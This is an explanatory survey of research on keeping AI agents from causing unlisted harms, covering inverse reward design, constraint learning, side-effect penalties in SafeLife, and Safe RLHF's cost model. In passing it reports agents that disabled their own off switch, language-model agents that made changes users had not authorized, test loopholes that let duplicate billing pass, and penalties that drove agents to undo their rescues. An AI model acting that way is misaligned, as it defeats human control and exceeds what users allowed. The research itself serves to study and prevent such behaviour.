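The number β measures how good the designer is at this. If β is 0, the designer picks a reward at random, and if β is very large, the designer almost always picks the best one. Bayes' rule then gives the robot's belief about the true weights, called the posterior:

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ(v)) / Z(w)

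P(w) is the prior, the robot's belief about w before it received the reward. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ(v′)) over every reward v′ that the designer could have written.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose Alice can write only two rewards. One penalizes grass and sends the robot along 6 dirt cells. The other ignores grass and sends it along a shortcut of 3 dirt cells and 1 grass cell. Each dirt cell has a true weight of −1, the true weight of grass is either −5 or 0, and β is 1.

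| True weight of grass | Value of the dirt route | Value of the shortcut | Chance that Alice penalizes grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −6 | −8 | 0.88 |
| 0 | −6 | −3 | 0.05 |

If the robot initially considers the two weights equally likely and Alice penalizes grass, it becomes about 95% confident that she dislikes grass. The dirt route is worth −6 in both rows, so exp(β w·φ(v)) is the same for both weights. The difference in their posterior probabilities comes entirely from Z(w), which accounts for the shortcut that Alice could have allowed but didn't.

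Lava also needs a weight. No training map contains lava, so the lava count is zero whichever reward Alice writes. Changing the weight of lava therefore changes neither exp(β w·φ(v)) nor Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, receiving the reward does not change the robot's belief about lava.

Z(w) has two terms when there are two possible rewards, but real-valued weights allow infinitely many rewards, and finding φ(v′) for each one means solving a planning problem. Z(w) also differs for each candidate w, so the robot can't ignore it as a constant.

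Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate Z(w) in two ways. The first adds up the terms for a random sample of possible rewards. The second replaces the sum over rewards with a sum over all the routes the robot could take. This second method amounts to pretending that Alice gave β demonstrations of the behavior her reward produces in training, and inferring her goals from them.

### Planning for the worst sampled reward

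The robot still has to decide what to do with its uncertainty. If it maximizes its expected reward, it behaves as though each weight were equal to its average, and the uncertainty makes no difference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weights from the posterior and have the robot choose the route whose worst result across the set is best:

chosen route = the route ξ that maximizes min over sampled w of w·φ(ξ)

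Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a short path crosses 4 dirt cells and 2 lava cells, and a detour crosses 10 dirt cells. Dirt has a weight of −1, and the robot has sampled four possible weights for lava.

| Sampled weight of lava | Short path | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | −20 | −10 |
| −2 | −8 | −10 |
| 0 | −4 | −10 |
| +6 | 8 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |
| Worst | −20 | −10 |

A literal robot gives lava a weight of 0 and takes the short path. A robot that maximizes expected reward also takes the short path, because that path's expected reward is −6, compared with −10 for the detour. The risk-averse robot takes the detour because it scores the short path at −20 and the detour at −10.

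The robot doesn't refuse to enter lava under all circumstances. If the detour were 21 cells long, it would cross the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared applying the worst case to the whole route with applying it to each step, and the stepwise version was much more robust. Suppose a route crosses lava and ice, both new. The whole-route version rates the route as badly as it should only if a single sample gives low weights to both. The stepwise version can take the weight of lava from one sample and the weight of ice from another.

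Worst-case planning also needs a point of comparison, because adding a constant to all of a sample's rewards can change which sample looks worst without changing which route is best under that sample. The best results came from measuring routes against the robot's average behavior in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this worked because the test maps usually offered a route much like the ones in training.

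### The Lavaland experiments

The experiments used a grid world called Lavaland and measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. The written weights, including the one on lava, were random, so a robot that took them literally could avoid lava by luck. In a second version, two sensors gave matching readings for every cell in training, but one read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. The robot couldn't tell from training which sensor the designer had meant to reward, so it went to the target that both sensors recognized.

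The harder versions had no lava indicator. Each cell produced 50 numbers whose distribution depended on the terrain. The designer wanted to give the target +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2, and forgot that lava might exist. The designer could either fit a linear formula to the raw numbers, using 1,000 samples of the known terrain, or train a classifier to sort cells into dirt, grass and target and weight its outputs by these values.

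Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plot the lava rates as bars without exact figures. With terrain indicators, inverse reward design reliably kept the robot out of lava that the literal robot entered. Results were essentially the same with raw observations, but both robots did worse with classifier outputs. The classifier had only three labels, so it had a fair chance of labeling at least one lava cell as the target, which attracted the literal robot. Inference also became harder for the inverse reward design robot, because it had to work out its uncertainty from terrain that the classifier had already sorted.

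The raw-observation result is the most relevant to unlisted harm, since the robot avoided something nobody had named for it. But the tests were easy in other ways. Lava covered only 5% of each map, so a safe route was usually available, and the designers were simulated. The method also has to solve a planning problem many times, which is practical on a small grid but would be much harder for a robot with cameras and a neural network.

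### Unknown prices in a cost list

The same reasoning can apply to a cost function. If the list doesn't mention an object, the robot can treat the object's cost as unknown instead of assuming it is zero.

In the room with three routes, route A crosses a hazard, route B breaks a vase and route C is a harmless detour. Suppose the designer wrote the cost function while testing in rooms without vases. The robot samples possible costs for breaking a vase, say 0, 0.5 and 1, and must stay within a budget of 0 under all of them. Only route C qualifies, so the robot avoids breaking the vase even though the designer never listed that as a hazard.

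If every route touched something new, no policy could meet this budget, and the multiplier would rise without limit. A designer would need a looser budget for uncertain costs than for known ones.

The reasoning leads to a very different conclusion for Safety Gym's free vase, because the vase is in the training arena. The robot assumes the designer wrote a cost function that works well in that arena. If the robot hits the vase there and the designer still assigns no cost, the robot should infer that hitting vases is acceptable. It should also infer that the Tartu bypass is acceptable, since the gap was on the training map.

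That inference is correct if the designer saw the vase and decided it didn't matter, but wrong if the designer never noticed it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of designer mistakes is simple and doesn't cover systematic errors. Inverse reward design therefore gives the most protection to objects that were absent when the designer wrote the list, and little to those that were present but overlooked.

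### Features without a weight and harms without a feature

Whether the robot becomes cautious also depends on what it can sense:

| Situation | Example | What the robot concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Present in training, but with no penalty | The free vase | Contact is probably acceptable |
| Absent from training, with its own feature | Lava with an indicator | The weight is unknown |
| Absent from training, with unusual sensor readings | Lava in the 50 raw numbers | The weight is unknown if the plausible rewards disagree about those readings |
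| Same readings as something safe | Lava that looks like dirt | It is safe |

In the last row, every possible reward gives the lava cell the same value as a dirt cell, so the worst case across the samples is no worse than dirt, and more samples wouldn't help. The agent in the earlier example, which dirties a rug it can't sense, has the same problem.

A sensor can also register the difference in a form the reward can't use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot received each terrain's color as red, green and blue values, a weighted sum of the three probably couldn't express what the designer wants. The true reward wouldn't be among the candidates, so the posterior would spread probability over wrong ones.

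Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives a theoretical result about such gaps for a robot that infers a person's preferences from orders. If the robot's model omits something the person cares about, the robot keeps a positive probability of acting suboptimally indefinitely. More orders don't fix this, because the model can't represent what was omitted.

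A robot might still notice that its features leave something out. According to *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), methods that track uncertainty usually assume that one of the candidate objectives is right. The paper proposes a robot that also measures how well its candidates explain a person's actions. Suppose someone keeps pushing a robot arm away from a vase, but the arm has features only for the table and a laptop. No weights on those two features explain the pushes, so the robot should put less trust in what it infers from the pushes. The robot can detect this way that its list of features is incomplete, but only after a person has intervened.

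### Harmless novelty and the choice of prior

Risk-averse planning makes the robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. Suppose the unfamiliar cells in the example with two lava cells really have a weight of +6. The short path is then worth 18 more than the detour, but the robot still takes the detour. A household robot encounters new carpets, toys and packaging all the time, and it would get little done if it avoided them all.

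The robot's caution depends on the prior. It takes the detour only if at least one sampled lava weight is below −3. If the prior allowed only weights between −2 and 2, the robot would drive through the lava every time. Training can't correct this, because it provides no information about lava. The designer still has to decide how bad an unnamed thing might be, even though they no longer have to name lava.

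The number of samples matters too. If 10% of the prior's probability lies below −3, 20 independent samples will all miss that region about 12% of the time, and the robot will then take the short path.

*Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) adapts the idea to robots that learn from human driving instead of a written reward. The method measures the uncertainty in each terrain's weight on a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (every value equally likely). If the uncertainty is above a chosen threshold, the terrain gets the lowest weight available. If it is below the threshold, the terrain gets its expected weight. This gives the robot one fixed reward before it sets out, so it doesn't have to plan with many samples along the way.

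In a simulated village, this robot avoided the dangerous terrain completely in two of three test scenarios, and in all three it spent less of its route there than robots using related methods. A standard method would have left the weight of an unseen terrain at its starting value, so a robot using it would have avoided that terrain only by chance. Ellis and colleagues also let a designer supply a prior that ranks terrains, which helps with terrain the designer has thought of.

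### Asking about what the reward leaves open

A robot that doesn't know how bad something is can ask a person. In the example with two lava cells, the short path's reward minus the detour's is −10, 2, 6 or 18, depending on the sampled weight. Always taking the short path therefore gains 4 on average over the detour. If a person who knows the right answer can veto the short path, the −10 becomes 0 and the average gain rises to 6.5. Asking is worth the difference of 2.5, minus any loss from the delay.

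Hadfield-Menell proves a general version of this. If the person always decides correctly, a robot never does worse by letting them stop it, and it does strictly better when it is unsure whether its plan is good or bad. A robot that is certain gains nothing by letting the person stop it, so a robot that treats a missing cost as zero has no reason to check. The result also depends on the person's judgment. In Hadfield-Menell's counterexample, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

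*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) turned the idea of asking into a method. In its example, Alice designs an assistant that buys flights. She likes cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. Her first reward counts only the price, so the assistant picks a $6 flight she doesn't want. She adds a penalty for layovers, the assistant picks the $7 nonstop flight, and she considers the job finished. Later it buys an overnight flight, because she forgot to penalize those.

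Ordinary inverse reward design doesn't prevent this mistake. The assistant learns from Alice's reward that the $7 flight was the best one available, which is true whether or not she minds flying overnight. To learn more, it has to find out how she ranks the worse options. In the active version, it asks her to choose between two rewards, one that would lead it to buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would lead it to buy an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, and the assistant infers that she dislikes flying overnight enough to pay extra to avoid it.

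The method picks the questions whose answers should reveal the most about the true reward. A question can ask the designer to choose from a short list of complete rewards, or to set the weights of a few features while the others stay fixed. Mindermann and colleagues tested both types on simulated designers, in a flight-shopping task with 20 features and a navigation task with 20 objects. With small lists, as few as five questions, even chosen at random, led to better decisions in new environments than the original method did. Actively choosing the questions improved the results further.

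But all the questions concern behavior in the training environment. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't infer the weight of a feature that is absent there, as lava was. Overnight flights were in Alice's training data but never affected her choice, so a well-chosen question could reveal her preference about them. No question about maps of dirt and grass can reveal what she thinks of lava. Mindermann and colleagues suggest designing new training environments as well as new questions. In a simulator, that could mean scattering objects from a large catalog across the maps, which would cover lava only if the catalog included it.

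### Finding neglected features in demonstrations

People who teach a robot by demonstration also leave things out. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person shows a robot arm how to carry coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances.

In the model, each feature has a true weight θ and a level of attention β, and the demonstrations depend only on the product βθ. If the product is zero, the demonstrations alone can't show whether the person doesn't care about the laptop (θ = 0) or wasn't paying attention to it (β = 0).

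The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people tend to keep what they are controlling fairly constant. It compares each feature's variance with the variance in simulations where an agent does or doesn't care about that feature. It then names the features that seem neglected and requests new demonstrations that take them into account.

In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations that followed such an explanation raised the learned reward's score by 0.021 on average. Demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018, and demonstrations given after watching the robot's own attempt lowered it by 0.016. Only when the robot had named a feature could the learning algorithm also give that feature extra weight, and it did so. The explanations always named the right feature, so the study tested whether explaining helps, but not whether the robot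 can identify the right feature itself.

A follow-up paper, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaces the extra demonstrations with questions that ask a person to choose between two movements. The robot keeps what it has learned about well-demonstrated features and resets neglected ones to a flat prior. Its questions then concentrate on the neglected features. In simulation, this improved the score over standard preference learning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. In another 12-person study, the new prior and the explanations each improved the result, and they worked best together.

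A language model rates how likely each feature is to be irrelevant to the task, and the higher that likelihood, the more tightly the robot holds the feature's weight near zero. This prevents pointless questions about features such as the distance to an apple. But if the language model wrongly rates a feature as irrelevant, the robot again assumes its weight is about zero. The simulations can't show how much damage this would do, because the irrelevant objects in them did have a weight of zero. Both methods also start from a list of candidate features, so neither lets the robot ask about something that isn't on the list.

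### Learning constraints from what experts avoid

Another line of work assumes that the task reward is known and infers the constraints from an expert's behavior. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two bridges. The lower bridge is on the shortest route, but in the real world there is a lion on it. The simulator has no lion, so an agent trained there takes the lower bridge. The expert takes the longer route, and from this the agent can infer that something is wrong with the lower bridge without knowing what.

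The method looks for constraints that make the expert's choices likely. If C is a set of forbidden states and actions, an allowed route with reward r has probability

P(route | C) = exp(βr) / (sum of exp(βr′) over all allowed routes)

and a forbidden route has probability 0. Suppose the lower bridge earns 10, the upper one earns 6 and β is 1. With no constraint, an expert would take the upper bridge only about 1.8% of the time. With the lower bridge forbidden, the expert would always take it. A single demonstration therefore makes the constraint about 56 times as likely, relative to no constraint, as it was before.

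Suppose a vase stands in a corner that no good route passes. Forbidding contact with it barely changes the probability of anything the expert does, so the demonstrations provide almost no evidence about it. Anwar and colleagues also add a training term that favors the smallest set of constraints that explains the data, so the vase will tend to stay unlisted. In inverse reward design, by contrast, a lack of evidence leaves the robot cautious. Favoring few constraints keeps the robot useful, but it protects only things that the expert visibly gave up reward to avoid.

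A related method, described in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), alternates between finding the constraint that best separates the states the learner visits from those the expert visits and retraining the learner to maximize reward under that constraint. If an expert always walks on the left of a corridor out of habit, the learned constraint may forbid the right side.

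*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) notes that existing methods of this kind may require many demonstrations, and proposes choosing new ones actively. It tests the idea on a simulated quadcopter and a real robot arm, among other systems. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) addresses the case where the learner has no unsafe examples. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* describes a trade-off in this kind of learning between staying conservative and favoring high-reward behavior that may include unsafe steps.

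Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023) use people's labels instead of expert behavior in *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*. Their method is for cases where the robot's description of the world is too crude to define the harm at any single step. People label whole episodes by severity, for example as mild, moderate or free of side effects, and a neural network learns to predict the label from the sequence of states and actions. A multiplier method then limits the share of episodes in each harmful category.

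The network can catch a harm that has no feature of its own, as long as something in the sequence indicates it. If pushing a box along a certain path always dirties a rug, the network can learn to recognize the path without sensing the rug. But it can learn about a harm only after the harm has happened and someone has noticed and labeled it. Low and colleagues collected their examples from an agent trained to ignore side effects, which is fine in a simulator but not in somebody's home.

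## SafeLife: penalizing change instead of naming hazards

Another approach needs neither a list of harms nor labeled examples of them. It penalizes an agent for changing its surroundings in general.

### The 2016 vase proposal

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water on the way. The robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and listing every such disruption may not be feasible.

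They proposed a simple test. An agent gets a goal such as moving a block, in a space full of obstacles such as vases, and the researcher checks whether it learns to avoid them without being told to. The obstacles change places at random every episode, so the agent can't just memorize a safe path. Safety Gym's uncharged vase would fit this test, but the agent also needs some incentive to leave the vase alone. Amodei and colleagues suggested penalizing "change to the environment", which gives the agent a reward of this form at each step:

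r − w × d(s, b)

Here s is the current state, b is a *baseline* state, d measures how different they are, and w is a fixed weight. They also suggested giving the agent a limited impact budget. In that version, d is a single cost function that covers every kind of change.

The argument for penalizing change is that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to do harm than good.

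### Choosing a baseline

The *starting-state baseline* is the world as it was when the agent began, and the *inaction baseline* is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, who eats it. A robot has to walk to a goal, and it can get there just as quickly without touching the dish.

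With the starting-state baseline, an eaten dish counts as a change, so the robot takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it. The inaction baseline already includes the customer eating the dish, so the robot has no reason to interfere.

The inaction baseline fails in a different case. The robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it reaches the end and breaks. If the robot had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a change. After collecting its reward, the robot puts the vase back on the belt to avoid the penalty.

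The *stepwise inaction baseline* avoids this by comparing the current state with the one that would have resulted if the robot had skipped only its latest action. The robot incurs the penalty for the rescue once and gains nothing by undoing the rescue.

| Baseline | Sushi dish | Vase on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The robot takes it from the customer | The robot rescues it |
| Inaction | The robot leaves it alone | The robot rescues it, then puts it back |
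| Stepwise inaction | The robot leaves it alone | The robot rescues it |

These are the typical outcomes, and a few ways of measuring change gave different ones.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) later identified a weakness in the stepwise version too. It describes a robot that opens the front door to go shopping. If the robot leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The robot is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase would break if the robot did nothing, so the robot has no incentive to close the door. The paper therefore recommends the inaction baseline that runs from the start of the episode.

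### How SafeLife works

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a larger test built on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell with exactly three living neighbors comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbors dies. All other cells stay as they are. Under these rules, a small disturbance can spread a long way.

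The agent moves around the grid and can add or remove living cells next to it. In creation tasks, it earns three points for each living cell it places in a blue area. In removal tasks, it earns one point for each red cell it clears. It then heads for an exit. In the benchmark levels, the exit opens once the agent has done at least half of its task. In navigation tasks, the agent only has to reach the exit.

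Green patterns appear among the blue and red ones but don't affect the reward. They play the role of the vase in the standard side-effects example, since the agent can destroy them without losing reward. Some levels also contain *spawners*, which keep producing yellow cells at random, so a yellow pattern soon grows back after the agent walks through it. A green pattern may not.

To score side effects, the benchmark runs the level for another 1,000 steps after the agent finishes, and does the same with a copy in which the agent never acted. For each run, it maps how often each square held a green cell. The score reflects roughly how much green would have to move, and how far, to turn one map into the other. Shifting a pattern by one square therefore adds little compared with destroying it. A score of 0 means the agent disturbed nothing. The results below are fractions of the highest possible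 score for each level.

Wainwright and Eckersley use this score only for testing. An agent trained on it could learn to protect green cells specifically, which would be no different from listing broken vases as a hazard.

### What competence achieves without a penalty

The first agents received only the task reward. Early in training, their side effects fell by 30% to 50% as they learned to concentrate on their goals. After that, they kept improving at their tasks but did not become safer. By the end, their side-effect scores on levels without spawners were 0.35 for creation and 0.27 for removal.

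The early fall probably came from wasting fewer actions. A beginner adds and removes cells almost at random, so it damages green patterns for no gain. Training removes this damage because it wastes time, but has no effect on damage that saves time or doesn't change the reward. In one navigation level, the easiest way to the exit leads through a fragile green pattern, and Wainwright and Eckersley note that an agent optimizing its reward will take it.

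Like the spread of caution in the robot with two speeds, this early reduction in harm is a by-product of something else. But a developer who compared a trained agent only with one that had just begun training could mistake the reduction for a sign that the agent was learning to avoid harm.

### Penalizing every change from the start

Wainwright and Eckersley then added a penalty with the starting-state baseline, which is easy to compute because it doesn't require simulating a world without the agent. The agent lost w points whenever a cell changed from its original value and got them back if it restored the cell. Changes to its own position and its goals weren't penalized.

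On levels without spawners, the penalty worked up to a point:

| Task | Penalty w | Share of possible task score | Green side effects | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creation | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 499 |
| Creation | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 773 |
| Creation | 1.5 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 980 |
| Removal | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 69 |
| Removal | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 153 |
| Removal | 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 566 |

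In the creation task, raising the penalty from 0 to 1.0 cut side effects by 40% and the task score by about an eighth. Side effects per unit of task score fell from 0.73 to 0.50, so the agent was working more carefully. Raising the penalty further to 1.5 left that ratio at 0.50, so the additional drop in side effects came only from the agent doing less work.

Results were much worse where the world changes by itself. On removal levels with spawners, a penalty of 0.5 lowered green side effects from 0.28 to 0.23 but raised disturbance of the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, nearly the most the level allowed. Random growth alone gives about 0.1. As in the sushi example, but on a larger scale, the penalty caused the kind of disruption it was meant to prevent. New yellow cells counted as changes from the starting state, so the agent kept destroying them, and the average episode grew from 131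 steps to 988.

On creation levels with spawners, a penalty of 1.5 cut the task score from 0.48 to 0.03. In the navigation task, even a penalty of 0.1 cut the share of levels completed from 64% to 6.7%, and green side effects didn't fall.

### Measuring lost options

Counting changed cells also ignores how serious a change is. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a box that blocks a robot's path. The robot can push the box aside or take a slightly shorter route that permanently wedges the box in a corner. Both moves are irreversible because the robot ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact starting position.

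*Relative reachability* measures the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state, compared with the baseline. As an invented example, suppose the robot could originally reach 100 arrangements of the room. Pushing the box aside rules out 5 of them, and wedging it in the corner rules out 40. Ignoring how far away each arrangement is, the penalties are 0.05 and 0.40. An older measure checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline state. It can't after either move, so both get the maximum penalty of 1. In the experiments, agents with the older measure wedged the box in the corner whichever baseline they used, while agents with relative reachability pushed it aside.

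*Attainable utility preservation* replaces states with goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which can be arbitrary, and the penalty for taking action a in state s is

average over goals i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing)|

where Q_i is the most reward the agent could expect to earn on goal i after that action. Breaking a vase changes this number for every goal that involves the vase.

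Relative reachability in its exact form compares every pair of states, which is impractical outside small grids, and SafeLife has billions of states. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) got attainable utility preservation to work there with a single auxiliary goal. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps. A neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the reward for the auxiliary goal. Its training included no information that green cells mattered. The agent then learned its real task, with a penalty for changing how well it could achieve the auxiliary goal.

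The table compares this agent with one that had no penalty:

| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Creation, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Creation with spawners | 39% | 11% higher |
| Creation, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Removal | About 75% | Similar |

Inactivity can't explain the results in the first two rows, since the agent earned more reward and still did less damage. Wainwright and Eckersley had speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance. Turner and colleagues answer that this may be true of the best possible policy but not necessarily of the policies that agents actually learn.

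Penalizing change from the starting state did better on side effects in the last two rows, but it earned less reward, and usually none with spawners. The auxiliary-goal method was also sensitive to its settings. Using four or eight auxiliary goals unexpectedly made the results worse, and with a high enough penalty the agent stopped moving. In the main comparison, Turner and colleagues tested agents on the same levels they had trained on. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, but they stayed below those of the agent with no penalty.

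### Reusing a safe agent on new tasks

Amodei and colleagues had also suggested learning what to avoid on some tasks and reusing it on others, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, tried this in SafeLife. They trained a "safe agent" whose only reward came from SafeLife's step-by-step measure of side effects. A second agent learned the task, with a penalty when its action probabilities differed greatly from the safe agent's.

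Miret and colleagues then froze the safe agent and reused it for other tasks. One trained on creation in a static world guided removal in a changing world, and one trained on removal in a static world guided creation in a changing world. Across 100 test levels, the reused safe agents gave results broadly similar to those of an ordinary side-effect penalty. On removal in a changing world, the agent trained with the ordinary penalty caused little damage but failed at its task, while the agents with a reused guide learned to do it. However, the researchers used one penalty weight for all four tasks, so a better-tuned penalty might have closed the gap.

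This supports Ray and colleagues' conjecture that a learned cost can transfer between tasks. It doesn't show that the cost transfers to new kinds of harm, because the safe agent had trained directly on a measure of side effects in the same cellular automaton.

### Deciding what counts as change

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that designers still have to choose a baseline, a measure of change and a weight, and that a poor choice leaves gaps in what the penalty covers. In their example, an AI system runs a chemical plant and incurs a penalty for each kilogram of waste. If one reaction releases 10 kg of harmless oxygen and another releases 2 kg of poison for the same output, the poisonous reaction incurs the smaller penalty. Raising the weight strengthens the incentive to choose it, until the penalty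 is high enough that the plant shuts down. The penalty displaces harm just as a hazard list does, even though the designer never wrote one.

Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If a self-driving car does nothing on a winding road, it crashes. Krakovna and colleagues point out that, measured against this baseline, the car would incur no penalty for spilling coffee on its seats, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

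The penalty can also block useful changes. It would discourage the plant's AI from capturing carbon dioxide even if the AI found a free way to do it, much as risk-averse planning kept a robot away from the pot of gold. Penalizing only losses of ability would leave more room for improvements. But in one test with the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled their own off switch, while agents penalized for both gains and losses did not.

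A designer may be able to protect what people value without knowing what it is. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals often preserves its ability to pursue the correct one too. The designer can then fix the reward later, because the agent hasn't destroyed anything it would need to pursue the corrected reward. The SafeLife results support this, since preserving the agent's ability to pursue one arbitrary goal protected green patterns that nobody had mentioned. But the argument covers only harms that affect what the agent can do later, and a robot that reads a private letter can still do everything it could before. Turner and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for effects far from the agent.

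Krakovna and colleagues reply that possible future tasks are easier to define than side effects. Their agent earns extra reward for staying able to reach randomly chosen goal states, excluding any that would have become unreachable anyway. In a puzzle with three boxes, an agent without this reward left all three stuck, while an agent with an approximate version of it caused 1.04 side effects per episode. Choosing goal states uniformly avoids deciding which tasks matter, but gives a trivial arrangement of boxes the same weight as one that somebody needs. They suggest learning the weights from human feedback, which again requires people to say what they value.

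Lindner and colleagues suggest having the agent ask the designer about a large measured change, instead of penalizing the agent for it. The plant's AI could then ask about carbon capture before giving it up. I find this the most convincing reply to the complaint about useful changes, but it doesn't help with the poison, which would register as the smaller change.

### Unrequested changes in software

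Attainable utility preservation is still in use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes its use when the designer's main reward may be wrong. Other recent work looks for side effects in office software, where a program can record every change exactly.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of changes that the user authorized, and any other change counts as a violation. This is close to Yudkowsky's whitelist. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs, with rates ranging from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests where the model should have asked first. When those tasks are excluded, 4.1% of successful runs still included an unauthorized change, such as commenting on an internal ticket after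 a request to answer a customer's email. The benchmark measures whether the user allowed a change, so a harmless extra comment counts the same as a damaging one.

Even in software, a check that nothing else changed can have gaps. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) added unrequested changes to correct runs on two benchmarks for software agents. In one task, the agent has to request money from coworkers who haven't paid for a dinner. The tests check that the agent hasn't edited or deleted any existing requests, and that the new ones match the amounts owed. They don't count the new requests, so an agent that bills a coworker twice passes. Three published training methods would give that run full reward.

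Abrich added a count to the tests for this task and for one about queuing songs, and the new versions rejected all six duplicates. He also applied them to 13 earlier agent runs that had passed the original tests. In one of those runs, the agent had started playing music nobody had asked for, and the new tests passed that run too.

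## Safe RLHF: a cost model built on fixed harm categories

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained a neural network, called the cost model, to score how harmful a chatbot's answer is. The network was trained on human judgments because a program can't log whether an answer would help somebody commit a crime, as it can log an AI agent's changes to a calendar. Annotators made these judgments by working through a fixed list of 14 kinds of harm. The cost model does the job that contact detection does in Safety Gym.

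### Two scores for each answer

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers from a language model, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

A single ranking forces people to weigh helpfulness against harm. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is more helpful, but a refusal is safer. Dai and colleagues had annotators rank the answers to each question once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, then trained the reward model on the helpfulness rankings and the cost model on the harmlessness rankings. Agreement between annotators was 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety, compared with 61.7% for a single combined ranking.

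### From a list of harms to one label

The 14 categories come from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a dataset of nearly 100,000 distinct question-and-answer pairs. A successor, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), has 265,000 pairs, 19 categories and a severity grade for each harm (minor, moderate or severe).

| Dataset | Harm categories |
|---|---|
| BeaverTails (14) | Hate speech and offensive language; discrimination, stereotypes and injustice; violence, aiding and abetting, and incitement; financial crime, property crime and theft; privacy violation; drug abuse, weapons and banned substances; non-violent unethical behavior; sexually explicit and adult content; controversial topics and politics; misinformation about ethics, laws and safety; terrorism and organized crime; self-harm; animal abuse; child abuse |
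| PKU-SafeRLHF (19) | Endangering national security; insulting behavior; discriminatory behavior; endangering public health; copyright issues; violence; drugs; privacy violation; economic crime; mental manipulation; human trafficking; physical harm; sexual content; cybercrime; disrupting public order; environmental damage; psychological harm; white-collar crime; animal abuse |

In both datasets, annotators judge a question and its answer together, so a good refusal of a dangerous request counts as safe. They check the pair against every category and label it unsafe if it poses a risk in at least one, and safe otherwise. The label does not show how many categories apply.

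For the first two weeks of the BeaverTails project, annotators judged safety in a single step, and the researchers rejected every batch of their work. The two groups disagreed about whether an incorrect answer is harmful and how a chatbot should discuss topics such as gun control. Breaking the judgment into 14 smaller ones, one for each harm category, raised agreement by about 15%. This is a good reason to use a list, even an incomplete one, because a cost model can't learn much from labels that depend on who wrote them.

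### How the cost model learns

Suppose an annotator ranks answer 1 as more harmful than answer 2. Let C be the cost model's score for an answer, and let s be +1 if the answer is unsafe and −1 if it is safe. Training minimizes this loss:

−log σ(C₁ − C₂) − log σ(s₁C₁) − log σ(s₂C₂)

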